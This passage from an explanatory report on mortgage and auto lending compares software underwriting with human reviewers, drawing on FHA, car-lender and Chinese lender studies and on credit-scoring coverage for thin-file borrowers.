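This is what "little change in default risk" means in the study, and it is easy to misread. A borrower with a score of 600 and a ratio of 50% was about as likely to fall behind after the change as before it. But there were more such borrowers, so the FHA's portfolio as a whole became riskier. By the study's rough calculation, the change increased FHA lending by 1.10% and the average delinquency rate by 1.61%, which would take it from 5.9% to about 6.0%. (The introduction to the May 2024 version gives the second figure in percentage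 points, which would be a far larger increase, but the body of the paper and the later version treat it as a relative change.)

Suppose that without the change, the FHA would have insured 10,000 loans, and 590 of them would have become delinquent. If the number of loans grows at the same rate as the dollars lent, the FHA insures 10,110 loans with the change, and about 606 become delinquent. The 110 extra loans therefore add about 16 delinquencies. So the review requirement had been keeping out roughly six borrowers who would have kept up with their payments for each one who would have fallen seriously behind.

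Whether that is a good trade depends on the costs. The lender in the earlier examples, which loses six times as much on a default as it gains on a repaid loan, would roughly break even on these borrowers. The FHA's position differs because it charges insurance premiums and many borrowers who fall 90 days behind later catch up. Gao and colleagues estimate that it could cover the added risk by raising its annual premium by 1.82 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), or about $36 a year on a $200,000 loan. Safer borrowers would also pay the increase, so they would subsidise the newcomers.

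That calculation also leaves out the harm a foreclosure does to the family. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the extra lending could leave borrowers worse off overall if risky borrowers underestimate their chances of default.

### Did the underwriters add anything?

If underwriters had been good at spotting borrowers who would fall behind, removing them should have noticeably raised the delinquency rate. For example, if 14% of the borrowers TOTAL accepts in this group would become delinquent, and underwriters approved 80% of the good borrowers and 40% of the bad ones, as in the earlier examples, about 7.5% of the approved loans would become delinquent. Removing the underwriters would nearly double that rate, to 14%.

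Gao and colleagues found nothing like that. The simplest explanation is that, among borrowers with the same score and debt ratio, underwriters approved good and bad risks at nearly the same rate. If so, review only adds delay and turns away good borrowers.

An insignificant result doesn't rule out a small increase in delinquency, though. The borrowers who moved from just below 43% to above it may also have been safer than their files suggested, which could have hidden higher delinquency among the newcomers. Loans at a ratio of 54% grew nearly fivefold after the change, but because manual approvals were limited, the study doesn't show how well underwriters would have chosen if they had been free to approve loans at that ratio.

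Wallace also objected that the data leave out loan features that could matter, including fees, the size of the down payment and the type of lender. Larger down payments probably didn't offset the new borrowers' other weaknesses. According to HUD's *Financial Status of the FHA Mutual Mortgage Insurance Fund FY 2025*, the average FHA home-purchase loan has been between 95% and 96% of the home's value for over a decade. The objection about fees is harder to dismiss.

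Her questions about TOTAL matter more for anyone hoping to apply the result elsewhere. She asked what kind of algorithm it is, what data the FHA fitted it on, and how often it wrongly accepts or refers someone. Gao and colleagues could say only that it uses over a hundred pieces of information and may be a logistic regression. Their study shows that underwriters added little to this model, but a lender with a worse scorecard might need them much more. Software doesn't always expand lending, either. In a randomised experiment on car loans that the paper cites, it approved fewer applicants than people did.

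The change also left some human review in place. Lenders still had to collect documents and apply the FHA's handbook to loans that TOTAL accepted. An FHA training module tells lenders to send an accepted loan to an underwriter if the file contains information that TOTAL can't evaluate, or if the borrower disputes $1,000 or more of bad debts on the credit report. For example, if a credit bureau mistakenly listed a stranger's $1,500 unpaid debt on an applicant's report and she disputed it, an underwriter would have to review her case however good her score was.

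The FHA stopped requiring review for a combination of high recorded risks, but review for doubtful or unusable evidence is a separate requirement. The study supports dropping the first requirement in this market, but it provides no evidence about dropping the second. Reviewing doubtful or unusable evidence could prevent hallucinated approvals, which the study didn't measure.

### What happens in a bad year

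The loans in the study date from 2015 to 2017, when the US economy was doing fairly well. Extra borrowers with little money to spare might have kept up their payments then but defaulted in a recession.

Gao and colleagues looked for this in the counties where unemployment rose most around the time of the change. Delinquency among low-score borrowers didn't rise there, and if anything it fell. That is reassuring, but a local rise in unemployment during a national expansion is a mild test. The longer follow-up is a harder test because, as Gao and colleagues note, it extends into the pandemic. They still found no significant effect. However, the pandemic was an unusual kind of stress because many borrowers were allowed to pause their payments.

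HUD's own figures give a rougher but longer view. It tracks loans that combine a credit score below 640, a loan above 95% of the home's value and a debt ratio above 40%. This group overlaps with the one in the study without matching it. The table shows the share of borrowers who missed at least three of their first six payments:

| Year of loan | All three risk factors | Other FHA loans |
|---|---|---|
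| 2016 | 1.12% | 0.32% |
| 2017 | 2.09% | 0.68% |
| 2019 | 1.81% | 0.62% |
| 2020 | 7.70% | 3.71% |
| 2025 | 3.52% | 1.15% |

Early defaults among the riskiest loans nearly doubled between 2016 and 2017, just after the FHA dropped its review requirement. They slightly more than doubled among other loans, most of which the requirement had never covered, so something other than the change probably caused much of the increase.

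In 2020, a bad year, the early default rate rose by 5.9 percentage points among the riskiest loans and by 3.1 points among the others. That meant almost twice as many additional early defaults per 100 loans in the riskiest group, even though the rate grew by a larger multiple among the safer loans. An insurer should care more about the percentage-point increase, because its claims depend on how many loans default.

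HUD argues that defaults this early reflect faulty underwriting more than unforeseen economic conditions. The 2020 figures are an exception, because underwriting for ordinary FHA borrowers can't have become six times worse in a year.

Fewer missed payments turned into losses than one might expect. HUD's loss rate on the riskiest loans was 3.70% for those made in 2019 and 3.76% for those made in 2020. Presumably most borrowers who stopped paying in the pandemic caught up or sold homes that had risen in value. Losses could be much worse in a recession in which house prices fell, but the record since 2016 doesn't include one.

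HUD's figures show that risky borrowers suffer more in a crisis, but none of them compare loans that software approved with loans that people approved. The higher risk is a reason to charge these borrowers more or lend to fewer of them. It is a reason to have people review their files only if reviewers can tell who would get through the crisis, and an underwriter in 2019 could not have known who would lose a job in 2020.

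### Why lenders had been turning them away

If the extra borrowers were no worse than similar ones whom underwriters had approved, it is odd that lenders had been denying them. Gao and colleagues' findings suggest that underwriters' workload was not the main reason. Workload could have mattered, because manual underwriting can take several weeks and some house sellers won't wait that long. But if it had been the main problem, the 2016 change should have helped most where lenders had the most applications to get through. Instead, lending grew by about 12% in the less congested markets and by about 5% in the most congested ones.

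Lenders' fear of the FHA fits the evidence better. When an insured borrower defaults and the lender claims on the insurance, the FHA may look for mistakes in the underwriting and make the lender pay for them. In those years, the government was also suing lenders over bad FHA loans under the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government. If an underwriter approved a borderline borrower by hand, someone could criticise that decision later. If the FHA's own model had accepted the borrower, the lender had less to worry about.

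Banks tend to be more cautious about this kind of risk than other mortgage lenders. After the change, their lending to low-score borrowers grew by 16%, compared with 11% at other lenders. Banks' greater caution may explain the difference, but they also differ from other lenders in many other ways.

Lenders also had a reason to avoid defaults altogether. Collecting payments on a mortgage in default cost about $2,357 in 2013, compared with $156 for one in good standing, according to an industry estimate that Gao and colleagues quote.

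Under this explanation, an underwriter who reviews referred cases expecting blame for bad loans and no credit for good ones will deny more of both. Training her to judge risk better won't help much. The lender, or the FHA, would have to change what happens to her when a loan she reasonably approved defaults.

### Who got the extra loans

The gains were uneven. Lending to White borrowers with scores below 620 grew by 11%, and lending to Black borrowers by only 1%, according to Gao and colleagues. Lending grew by 14% among borrowers whose income, relative to what is typical in their area, was above the midpoint, and by 4% among those below it. Delinquency didn't rise significantly in any of these groups, so the lenders weren't simply running out of safe Black or low-income borrowers.

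The software might have accepted fewer Black applicants, or fewer of them might have applied for larger loans. To separate the two, Gao and colleagues modeled how much people want to borrow. They assumed that demand varies smoothly, with about as many people wanting a ratio of 44% as 43%, so any sharp break at 43% must come from lenders. On that assumption, differences in approval explain only 32% of the gap between White and Black borrowers, and differences in demand explain the rest. Black borrowers may have had less cash for a purchase, or may not have heard that the rule had changed. Differences in approval explain more of the gap by income.

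One of Wallace's main criticisms was that the benefits were uneven. She suggested that a machine-learning model can reduce the average error and still rate some groups as riskier than older methods did. The 32% estimate is consistent with that, but it also implies that even a perfectly fair model wouldn't have closed most of the racial gap. Borrowers who have given up on getting a mortgage don't benefit from a better approval rule until someone tells them about it.

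Using credit-bureau records, Gao and colleagues estimate that people who bought homes because of the change moved to school districts rated one to two points higher on a ten-point scale. Interest rates on loans above the 43% line didn't change.

### Referral after 2019

The 2019 reversal, in which people took back some of the software's cases, is hard to use as a second test. Outsiders can't easily identify which loans the new criteria affected, and Gao and colleagues found that the reversal had only a small effect on the number of loans to the original group.

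The FHA had only asked for a person to review the loans flagged for manual underwriting, but analysts quoted in Inside Mortgage Finance's *Higher-Risk Loans in Peril Under FHA’s Revised Policy* (2019) expected that many of these loans would never get FHA insurance. HousingWire's *Latest FHA shift to mitigate risks may shut out some homebuyers* reported that some lenders had the same worry about loans they were already processing.

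Loans with all three of HUD's risk factors peaked at 11.6% of FHA lending in 2019 and fell to 8.4% by 2025. The new referrals may have contributed to the decline, but borrowers' average credit scores also rose over the last four of those years, which would have reduced the share anyway.

Referrals to human reviewers may increase. In January 2026, Inman's *FHA Builds Record Reserves Against A Gathering Storm* (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering tighter underwriting for borrowers with several risk factors. The FHA's insurance fund doesn't obviously need more capital, since in September 2026 it held 10.29% of the value of the loans it insures, against a legal minimum of 2%, according to EconoTimes' *Mortgage Groups Press FHA To Cut Insurance Premiums As Fund Stays Strong* (2026).

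The effect of a referral on a borrower now depends largely on the lender's own rules, which can be stricter than the FHA's. One mortgage company's *FHA Overlays* (2026) allows scores from 580 to 619 with debt ratios up to 55% if the software approves the borrower, but requires a score of at least 620 for manual underwriting. If TOTAL refers an applicant with a score of 600, this lender's rules end her application before she gets the human review that the FHA's rules call for.

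## How good human reviewers are and what review costs

The FHA study suggests that underwriters added little to a good scorecard, but those underwriters worked under strict limits and had reason to fear blame for bad loans. A US car lender produced better evidence of what people can do by testing its underwriters against software on randomly assigned applications.

### Underwriters against software

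The lender buys loans from car dealers. When a customer wants to finance a car, the dealer sends the application to several lenders, and those that want the loan bid for it by offering terms. From 2013, this lender assigned each application at random to either an underwriter or a program that did the underwriter's whole job. Jansen, Nguyen and Shams compared the results in *Rise of the Machines* (2025). According to their 2021 slides, about two million applications led to roughly 140,000 loans. The borrowers were risky, and about 23% defaulted.

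The underwriters' loans earned a profit of 26.4% on the money invested, and the program's loans earned 2.7 percentage points more. The program's loans also had a default rate 1.6 points lower, a relative reduction of 6.8%, even though the program charged 0.44 points more interest. About two-fifths of the loans were still running, so the researchers estimated their remaining payments. Among the nearly 19,000 loans that had reached the end of their original term, the difference in profit was similar, at 2.5 points in the program's favor.

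According to the abstract of *Rise of the Machines*, people and software performed similarly on simple, low-risk loans, and people did much worse on risky and complex ones. The online appendix by Jansen and colleagues gives the program's profit lead in percentage points, with borrowers split into thirds by credit score and by debt relative to income:

| | Lowest scores | Middle scores | Highest scores |
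|---|---|---|---|
| **Most debt** | 5.31 | 3.52 | 2.44 |
| **Middling debt** | 3.98 | 2.92 | 2.45 |
| **Least debt** | 2.39 | 1.77 | 2.64 |

The lead is about twice as large for the riskiest borrowers as for the safest. This is a problem for a lender that refers its hard cases to people, because these underwriters did worst on those cases.

The underwriters may have had trouble with complexity rather than risk. Jansen and colleagues rated a loan as complex if forecasts for similar past loans had tended to be far off. When they considered complexity and predicted risk together, the program's lead grew with complexity but not significantly with risk. This may be because the underwriters used guidelines to sort applicants into a few risk tiers, each with its own interest rate, while the program put all the facts into one equation. An applicant with an old bankruptcy, high debts and a large down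 payment doesn't fit neatly into a tier.

The underwriters' pay is another possible explanation. They earned an average of $41 per contract, plus a quarterly amount that depended on how their loans performed. An underwriter gets the $41 only if the dealer accepts her bid, which is more likely at a lower interest rate. On a $15,000 loan, a rate 0.44 points lower costs the lender about $66 in the first year. Agarwal and Ben David describe a similar arrangement, a fixed salary plus a bonus, as usual for loan officers.

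One of the lender's own rules provides the clearest sign of this conflict. High-risk borrowers seeking more than 125% of the car's value needed an exception and had to pay a higher rate. The underwriters' loans clustered just below that line, where the underwriters could still offer a competitive rate. The program's profit lead on those loans was 7.5 percentage points, compared with 2.3 points on loans with nearby loan-to-value ratios.

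Sasha Indarte (2021), an economist at Wharton who discussed the paper at a conference, asked whether complexity and pay are separate explanations, since complex loans may be easier to manipulate. Indarte suggested checking whether the clustering was stronger among complex loans, and whether the underwriters beat the program at maximising their own pay. The answer matters for referral because a lender can fix bad incentives by changing the bonus, but that won't help an underwriter who can't weigh so many facts at once.

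Indarte also wanted data on rejected applicants, to check that the two groups started out alike. Jansen and colleagues had no such data, so they couldn't make this check or count the good borrowers that each side turned down. The experiment also doesn't test referral directly. The underwriters saw a random half of all applications and worked from guidelines, whereas a reviewer in a referral system sees selected cases and can start from the software's estimate. The experiment is good evidence against replacing that estimate with an underwriter's judgment, but not against asking an underwriter to check a doubtful fact, which is a different task.

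### What loan officers add to a recommendation

A lender in China's Zhejiang province let software make all its lending decisions from 2021 to mid-2023. After regulators capped interest rates, the lender could no longer charge risky borrowers enough to cover their risk, and the software denied so many of them that it held back the company's growth. The company then hired loan officers to make the final decisions.

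In *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (2025), Chen, Cheng and colleagues studied about 18,500 loans that these officers approved for small-business owners in 2024. The software recommends approving or denying each application and, either way, suggests an amount, an interest rate and a term. An officer then decides after an online meeting of about 30 minutes with the applicant and the employee who handled the application.

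The software had recommended denial for 60.9% of the loans in the sample. The officers also lent for longer than it suggested, with an average credit line of 161,846 yuan instead of 126,947, at 14.5% interest instead of 18.2%.

Chen and colleagues estimated what each loan would have earned on the software's terms. Compared with those estimates, the officers reduced profit by an average of 0.5% of the amount lent. The officers improved the result on 52% of loans and the median effect was almost zero, but some very large losses pulled the average down.

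The officers' contribution varied with the circumstances. This table shows how it differed from their contribution on other loans, in percentage points of the amount lent:

| Circumstance | Difference in profit added |
|---|---|
| Officer noted support from the borrower's family | +0.86 |
| Officer explained a past or current lawsuit | +0.60 |
| Officer wrote long comments | +0.52 |
| Officer and borrower had the same home town | −1.05 |
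| Officer was behind colleagues on approvals | −0.70 |
| Last working hour on a Friday | −0.63 |
| Borrower had loans from other lenders | −1.39 |
| Officer had little experience of the industry | −0.68 |
| Busiest hours of the day | −0.24 |

The top three rows reflect soft information, facts that are hard to record as data. One officer noted that a client with a pending court case was the plaintiff, which made the case much less worrying. An underwriter adds value in the same way by discovering that a late payment belongs to someone else.

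The next three rows reflect pressures on the officers. The company showed them on a large screen how many loans their colleagues had approved. In July 2024, it began giving the default rate of an officer's past loans as much weight as the number of approvals. After that, the home-town and Friday effects were no longer significant, and soft information helped more. But complex applications and busy hours hurt the officers' results more than before, perhaps because the officers were trying to decide more carefully.

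The profit measure partly reflects which borrowers repaid, and this weakness affects the whole table. Suppose the software suggests lending 100,000 yuan and the officer lends 130,000. If the loan is repaid and earns 15%, she appears to have added 4,500 yuan of profit. If the borrower defaults and the lender loses 40%, she appears to have lost 12,000, though she made the same change. Borrowers with loans from other lenders may default more often, and that alone could make the officers look worse on them, without any lapse in judgment.

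The calculation also assumes that the lender would have made every loan on the software's terms, including the 60.9% that the software would have denied. The average loss of 0.5% therefore mostly reflects the terms the officers set, and is little evidence of how well they chose borrowers. Chen and colleagues report that the loans the software would have denied earned less than the others, but don't say how much less. The lender hired the officers to find good borrowers whom the software would have denied, but the study can't show how many they found. It also has no data on the applicants the officers denied.

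### Car loans in the pandemic

Many US car lenders already use software that can refuse to decide. It approves some applications, denies others, and sends the rest to an analyst because their terms fall outside its automatic limits or their data are missing or inconsistent. *When Models Fail* (Khoei, 2025) examined whether human reviewers became more useful when COVID-19 suddenly changed the economy.

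Khoei studied new-car loans from 2018 to 2022. At Nissan's finance company, the share of loans approved by software jumps by 16 percentage points at a credit score of 720. At Volkswagen's, it jumps at 660 and 700. Borrowers just above and just below these scores are otherwise much alike, so if one group defaults more often, the likely cause is how the lender made its decisions.

Khoei found no significant difference between automated and manual loans before the pandemic. She estimates that afterwards, automated loans were 3.6 percentage points more likely to default within a year and 14.3 points more likely to default within three.

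The exact three-year figure is doubtful, because only 2.7% of all loans near these scores defaulted within three years. The method divides the jump in defaults at the cutoff by the jump in automation, which was only about 6 to 8 percentage points in the main estimates, so an error of 0.1 points in the jump in defaults changes the estimate by more than one point. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 2.5 to 26 points, so the evidence supports the direction of the effect much better than its size.

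Khoei also compared lenders that rely almost entirely on software, such as Ford Credit and Capital One, with lenders that use both software and people. Three-year default rates rose 2.6 percentage points at the automated lenders relative to the mixed ones. This estimate is more believable, but the mixed lenders had riskier customers. Before the pandemic, 8.3% of their loans defaulted within three years, against 2.2% at the automated lenders. If government relief helped riskier customers more, defaults would have fallen at the mixed lenders, making the automated ones look worse by comparison. Khoei adjusts for borrowers' incomes and credit scores in each period, which reduces this problem but may not remove it.

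Khoei's explanation is that analysts could react to news that relief payments and paused debts had temporarily raised credit scores, and that some industries were laying people off. A model could not adjust until new repayment records came in. Her finding that automated loans became larger relative to the value of the car than manual loans did supports this. The gap in defaults later narrowed, which would make sense if lenders had updated their models by then. But Khoei has no record of the analysts' reasoning and infers it from the loans.

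Old patterns can change in a crisis. Fritsch and Prescott (2026), in *Macroeconomic Parameter Instability in Auto Loan Loss Models*, found that unemployment had a weaker effect on car-loan defaults in both the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 recession than earlier data implied. But a model that missed this change would have predicted too many defaults and been too cautious, while Khoei's explanation depends on models that were not cautious enough.

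### Do these results conflict?

The findings differ most for risky borrowers. In the car-loan experiment, software outperformed human reviewers by the widest margin on borrowers with low credit scores and high debts. During the pandemic, one-year defaults at automated lenders rose most among borrowers with below-average scores. The timing could explain the difference, since the experiment's data end in July 2019 and don't cover a shock like COVID-19.

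Khoei considers her pre-pandemic result consistent with the experiment, because both show little difference at high credit scores. The two agree only loosely, because a high score at a lender that specialises in risky borrowers is probably well below Nissan's cutoff of 720, and the program was still more profitable on the experiment's safest borrowers.

In the Chinese study, officers did worse when an application was complex, as in the experiment, and better when they knew something the software didn't, as Khoei believes the analysts did. People seem to be poor at combining many recorded facts but useful when they can discover a new one or recognise that an old one has become misleading.

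A referral band doesn't make that distinction, so it sends an underwriter the files of both the woman with a stranger's late payment on her record and an applicant rated just as risky because she has five other loans. These studies suggest the underwriter will probably do no better than the software on the second file, and may do worse.

The pandemic study offers a reason to keep underwriters even if they add nothing in ordinary years. The lender would have to pay for them every year, as a form of insurance, and give them enough real cases to keep their skills.

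### The workload

In Khoei's full sample of 4.45 million new-car loans, software approved 83.7% and people approved the rest. People approved almost none of the loans at Ford Credit, more than half at Nissan, and all of them at Fifth Third Bank.

These are shares of loans, which can differ a lot from shares of applications. Suppose software receives 1,000 applications, approves 500, denies 200 and refers 300 to analysts, who approve 100. Software has then approved 83% of the resulting loans, but people have reviewed 30% of the applications.

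The same caution applies to Upstart, an online lending platform. Upstart said software handled 91% of its loans without human intervention in the third quarter of 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Upstart Says Originations Leap as Consumer Credit Strength Improves*. Upstart (2025) also reported a conversion rate of 20.6% for the quarter, so most inquiries didn't lead to a loan. The 91% is a share of loans made, so an applicant who gave up when someone asked for a payslip would not be counted at all.

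The Chinese lender provides the best figure for review time. At 30 minutes per meeting, an officer who approved the company average of 792 loans in 2024 spent 396 hours, or about 50 eight-hour days, in meetings on those loans. This excludes the applicants she denied and the time she spent reading files. If each employee costs $40 an hour (an invented figure), the officer and the colleague who joins her cost $40 per meeting. The $50 review in the earlier examples is therefore a reasonable guess for a short conversation about a loan, but probably too low for a mortgage.

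Reviews at the US car lender must have been much cheaper. It received about 14 applications for every loan it made, so $41 per contract works out at roughly $3 per application. That excludes the quarterly pay and all other costs, but an underwriter on those terms can't have spent half an hour on each file. Human review was very different at the two lenders, so a result from one may not apply to the other.

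Good figures on delay are scarcer. In an early draft of the car-loan paper, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), Jansen, Nguyen and Shams report that the lender paid out the program's loans 4.3% faster. But they measured the time from the customer's signature to the payment, which includes several days the lender spent checking documents after making its bid, so the figure doesn't show how long anyone waited for a decision.

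None of these studies reports how many applicants left while they waited. These departures would be especially hard to count in car lending, because a dealer who gets tired of waiting accepts another lender's bid. To the slow lender, this looks the same as losing on price.

A lender could measure how many borrowers it loses to waiting by giving a random half of its borderline applicants an immediate decision and sending the rest to review. It needs the first group for comparison because some people turn down even an instant offer. If 12% of applicants approved instantly don't take the loan, and 30% of those whom reviewers approve or would have approved are gone by the end, waiting accounts for about 18 of those 30 percentage points. To count the second group properly, reviewers would have to finish the files of applicants who had already left.

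The number of reviewers is also hard to change quickly. Khoei argues that lenders wanted more manual review during the pandemic but couldn't get it, because their analysts were already busy and new ones take a long time to train. She reports that lenders with analysts moved about 2.6% of their loans from software to people, but her summary figures are hard to reconcile with this. They imply that, near the Nissan and Volkswagen cutoffs, software approved about 28% of loans before the pandemic and about 41% afterwards. These two lenders, at least, apparently relied more on software just when Khoei finds that it was performing worse.

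A rush of applications can make reviews worse as well as slower. At the Chinese lender, officers contributed less in the busiest hours and in the half hour before dinner. The effects were small, and officers may have received different kinds of files at different times of day. The earlier calculations treated a long queue only as a delay. If tired reviewers also make more mistakes, the case for referral on a busy day is even weaker than those calculations suggest.

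### When reviewers follow the software

A reviewer who sees the software's suggestion may simply accept it, a tendency called automation bias, or deference. Accepting is quick, and if the loan goes bad, she can say that she followed the system. The file will record a human decision even though the software effectively made it.

In the earlier example with 1,000 applicants, forced response earned the lender $490,000, and referring 200 people to independent reviewers earned $514,000. Suppose the software marks each of those 200 files with the decision it would have made, and the reviewers always agree. The lender approves the same people as under forced response but spends $10,000 on reviews, so profit falls to $480,000. Recall stays at 78.8%, or drops if any applicants leave while waiting. If the reviewers follow the mark on only some files, chosen at random, referral earns less than forced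 response once that share passes about 70%.

Reviewers who defer to the software also fail to catch hallucinated approvals. If the software copies an applicant's stated income into the field for verified income and suggests approval, a reviewer who trusts the field will approve the loan without looking for a payslip.

Without data on denied applicants, nobody can tell how often the Chinese officers followed the software. It had opposed 61% of the loans they approved, but they could still have followed it in most cases. Suppose the software recommends approving 1,000 applicants and denying 9,000, and the officers approve 780 of the first group and 1,220 of the second. Then 61% of their approvals go against the software, but they have followed it in 86% of all cases.

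Reviewers can also ignore good advice. Chen and colleagues note that people sometimes distrust an algorithm even when it is more accurate than they are, and that officers may overrule it to show that the company still needs them. A lender that set a target for overrides to reduce officers' deference to the algorithm would encourage them to reject good advice.

Giving people more freedom to depart from a program's recommendations can help, at least in some settings. Chen and colleagues describe a field experiment by Costello, Down and Mehta on trade credit, in which a business lets its customers pay later. All the participants received a program's recommendations, and half had extra discretion to depart from them. On average, the extra discretion reduced credit risk more, especially with private companies that had no social media accounts. This suggests people helped most where the program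 had little information.

The information a reviewer sees probably matters too. The analysts in Khoei's study don't see all the factors behind the software's assessment, and they evaluate the application themselves. This should make them more independent, but an analyst who doesn't know why the software referred an application may spend her time on the wrong part of the file. A lender could tell her the reason for the referral, such as "two addresses don't match", and withhold the suggested decision until she has recorded her own.

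The lender could then test for deference by showing reviewers the software's suggestion first on a random sample of files. If reviewers deny 90% of the applicants marked for denial, but only 65% of similar applicants when they can't see the mark, seeing it accounts for the difference of 25 percentage points. That doesn't prove the extra denials are wrong, since the software's suggestions may be more accurate than the reviewers' own judgments. To find out whether reviewers notice mistakes, the lender could include test files with a deliberate error, such as a stranger's late payment, and a suggestion based on it. Catching 45 of 50 such errors would show that a reviewer is doing the job, while catching only 5 would show that the review mostly adds delay.

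## Which applicants are most often left undecided

Some applicants are left undecided before a lender assesses them, because their credit records are too sparse to produce a credit score. About one in eight US adults lacked a score for this reason in 2020.

### People without a credit score

FICO produces the most widely used US credit scores from credit bureau files. According to its *Introduction to Credit Scoring*, it scores a file only if at least one account has been open for six months and a lender has reported on at least one account in the past six months. Someone who opens her first credit card in March therefore has no score until September. A widower who paid off his mortgage and closed his cards four years ago also has no score, even if he always paid on time.

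The CFPB's latest count is for December 2020. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB’s credit invisibles estimate*, gives these shares of US adults:

| | 2010, as first published | 2010, corrected | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No credit file | 11.0% | 5.8% | 2.7% |
| File with no recent activity, no score | 4.1% | 7.6% | 5.9% |
| File with too little information, no score | 4.2% | 5.1% | 3.9% |
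| Scored | 80.7% | 81.6% | 87.5% |

In 2015, the CFPB originally estimated that 26 million adults had no credit file in 2010, about twice the true number. It estimates this group by subtracting the number of credit files from the number of adults, and its old sample left out files that contained only closed accounts, debts in collection or deferred student loans. People with those files were therefore counted as having none. Most of them had no credit score, so the correction only lowered the total share of adults without a score from 19.3% to 18.5%.

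By 2020, the total had fallen to 12.5%, or about 32 million people. Roughly four in five of them had some credit file, so a lender that receives no score can often still review a file. The update doesn't break the figures down by race or income.

### Should a thin file get a score?

FICO and its main competitor, VantageScore, disagree about this, and both have scores to sell.

FICO's *To Score or Not to Score?* (2018) argues that a misleading score may be worse than none. FICO built an experimental score for people whose files held only debts in collection or adverse public records. It ranked them only a little better than guessing would. Its Gini index, another measure of ranking accuracy, was 0.147, compared with 0.6 to 0.8 for people FICO already scores. These figures are equivalent to AUCs of 0.57 and 0.80 to 0.90.

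Selective labels made the problem worse. Only 18.8% of these people had a repayment record over the next two years. Lenders had probably approved that minority because of a good income or savings, so a model trained on their records would tend to overrate the rest.

VantageScore (2022) reports a much better result. Its 4.0 score had a Gini of 52.1 out of 100 (an AUC of about 0.76) among the people it newly covers.

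The two figures are compatible because FICO's describes some of the hardest files and VantageScore's is an average over very different people. In another article, FICO divides inactive files into two groups. About 7.4 million belong to "credit retired" people, typically in their seventies, who nearly always paid on time and then stopped borrowing. About 8.8 million belong to younger people who lost access to credit, often after financial trouble.

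Suppose 3% of the first group and 40% of the second would default. A score based only on group membership would have an AUC of 0.76, the same as VantageScore's. But it couldn't tell good borrowers from bad ones among the 8.8 million, the people most likely to want a loan.

A score also helps only if it is high enough. In *Methodology Update*, Haughwout, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the New York Fed, which doesn't sell credit scores, counted about 33 million people whom VantageScore 4.0 covers and an older Equifax score doesn't. They found that 83% of these people had scores below 660, and they expect the immediate effect on access to credit to be limited. The remaining 17%, about 5.6 million people, is close to the 5 million extra creditworthy mortgage borrowers that VantageScore (2026) says it can reach.

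The gains may also be uneven. In figures based on 2018 data, VantageScore (2022) gave a score of 620 or more to 38% of newly covered White people, but to 29% of newly covered Black and Hispanic people. A low score could leave someone worse off than no score if the lender sends unscored applicants to an underwriter but automatically denies anyone who scores below 620.

Nobody outside the industry has yet shown how newly scored mortgage borrowers repay. VantageScore claims that they carry the same risk as existing borrowers. It points out that the loan histories Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac released in July 2026 contain only mortgages made under FICO's criteria, so they can't be used to test this claim. A FICO-commissioned study of nearly 20 million mortgage accounts found that FICO's newer score, FICO 10T, outperformed VantageScore 4.0, according to National Mortgage Professional's *VantageScore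 Says Latest Assessment Confirms Mortgage Performance Edge*. Because that study compared the scores on existing mortgages, it is weak evidence about people who couldn't get one.

New loans should eventually provide better evidence, but those made this autumn won't provide much evidence about defaults for a year or two. As of September, every lender selling to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac could use VantageScore 4.0 (Once, 2026, *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately*). The score appeared in 37% of that month's Desktop Underwriter applications (Bolivar, 2026, *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*), and by late November it had passed 20% of the mortgage securitization market (Rodriguez, 2026, *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*). Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had not yet adopted FICO 10T in September (Sinnock, 2026,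 *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*).

Meanwhile, the best independent evidence concerns lenders that collected new information instead of stretching a sparse file:

- In Peru, a bank offered loans to small businesses whose owners passed a psychometric test. Arráiz, Bruhn and colleagues (2018), in *Are Psychometric Tools a Viable Screening Method*, used the test's pass mark to estimate its effect. Among applicants with no credit history, it raised the use of such loans by 54 percentage points without worsening repayment.
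- In Mexico, Chioda and Gertler, in *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, found that data from a delivery app predicted creditworthiness for people with no credit history.
- *Behavior Revealed in Mobile Phone Usage Predicts Credit Repayment* reports that call records predicted default better than credit bureau data did among a South American phone company's customers with thin files.

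This is compatible with FICO's estimate that data from outside the credit file could give over 70% of unscorable people a meaningful score. A blank score is therefore a reason for a lender to ask for rent or bank records.

### Why one threshold refers some groups more often

People with scores can face a milder version of this problem. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used credit files on 50 million US consumers to test how well an older VantageScore predicted default among mortgage applicants. For applicants whom lenders had denied, they checked whether the person later fell 90 days behind on a car loan, credit card or home-equity loan. The score's AUC was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for the poorest quarter than for everyone else.

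Credit scores were less precise for minority applicants mostly because of differences in their credit files, rather than the design of the scoring model. Blattner and Nelson trained their own models and found that neither using a separate model for each group nor giving minority applicants extra weight narrowed the gap in precision much. Differences in the files, such as fewer loans and shorter histories, explained about half of that gap. They estimate that making scores equally precise for everyone would cut the gap in mortgage approval rates by about half.

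To see how imprecision leads to referral, suppose 1,000 applicants have long credit histories and 1,000 have short ones. In each group, 120 would default. The lender refers anyone between 6.6% and 23.4%, as before. (These figures are invented.)

| Estimated risk | Long histories | Short histories | Lender's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 600 | 225 | Approve |
| 12% | 200 | 700 | Refer |
| 36% | 200 | 75 | Deny |

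Both sets of estimates are calibrated, and the lender applies one rule to everyone. But when a file contains little information, the estimate stays near the average, which here falls inside the band, so the lender refers 20% of the first group and 70% of the second.

Whether less information leads to more referrals depends on where a group's average risk lies relative to the band. If average risk in both groups were 4%, most applicants with short histories would get an estimate near 4%, and the lender would approve them without review.

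### When refusal widens the accuracy gap

The group that a system refers most often can also get the worst decisions when the system does decide. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) explains how, using the distribution of the model's margins in each group. A margin is the model's confidence in a prediction, counted as positive if the prediction is right and negative if it is wrong. A refusal threshold removes predictions with margins near zero. Accuracy improves if the remaining predictions are mostly correct, but a group with many confident errors may gain little accuracy or even lose some.

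This tends to happen when a model relies on a clue that works for most people and fails for some. Suppose people with several credit cards have usually repaid, so a scorecard treats a lack of cards as a bad sign. For a small community that avoids cards on principle, the clue is worthless, but the model is just as confident. The results might look like this (again invented):

| | Majority | Small community | Everyone |
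|---|---|---|---|
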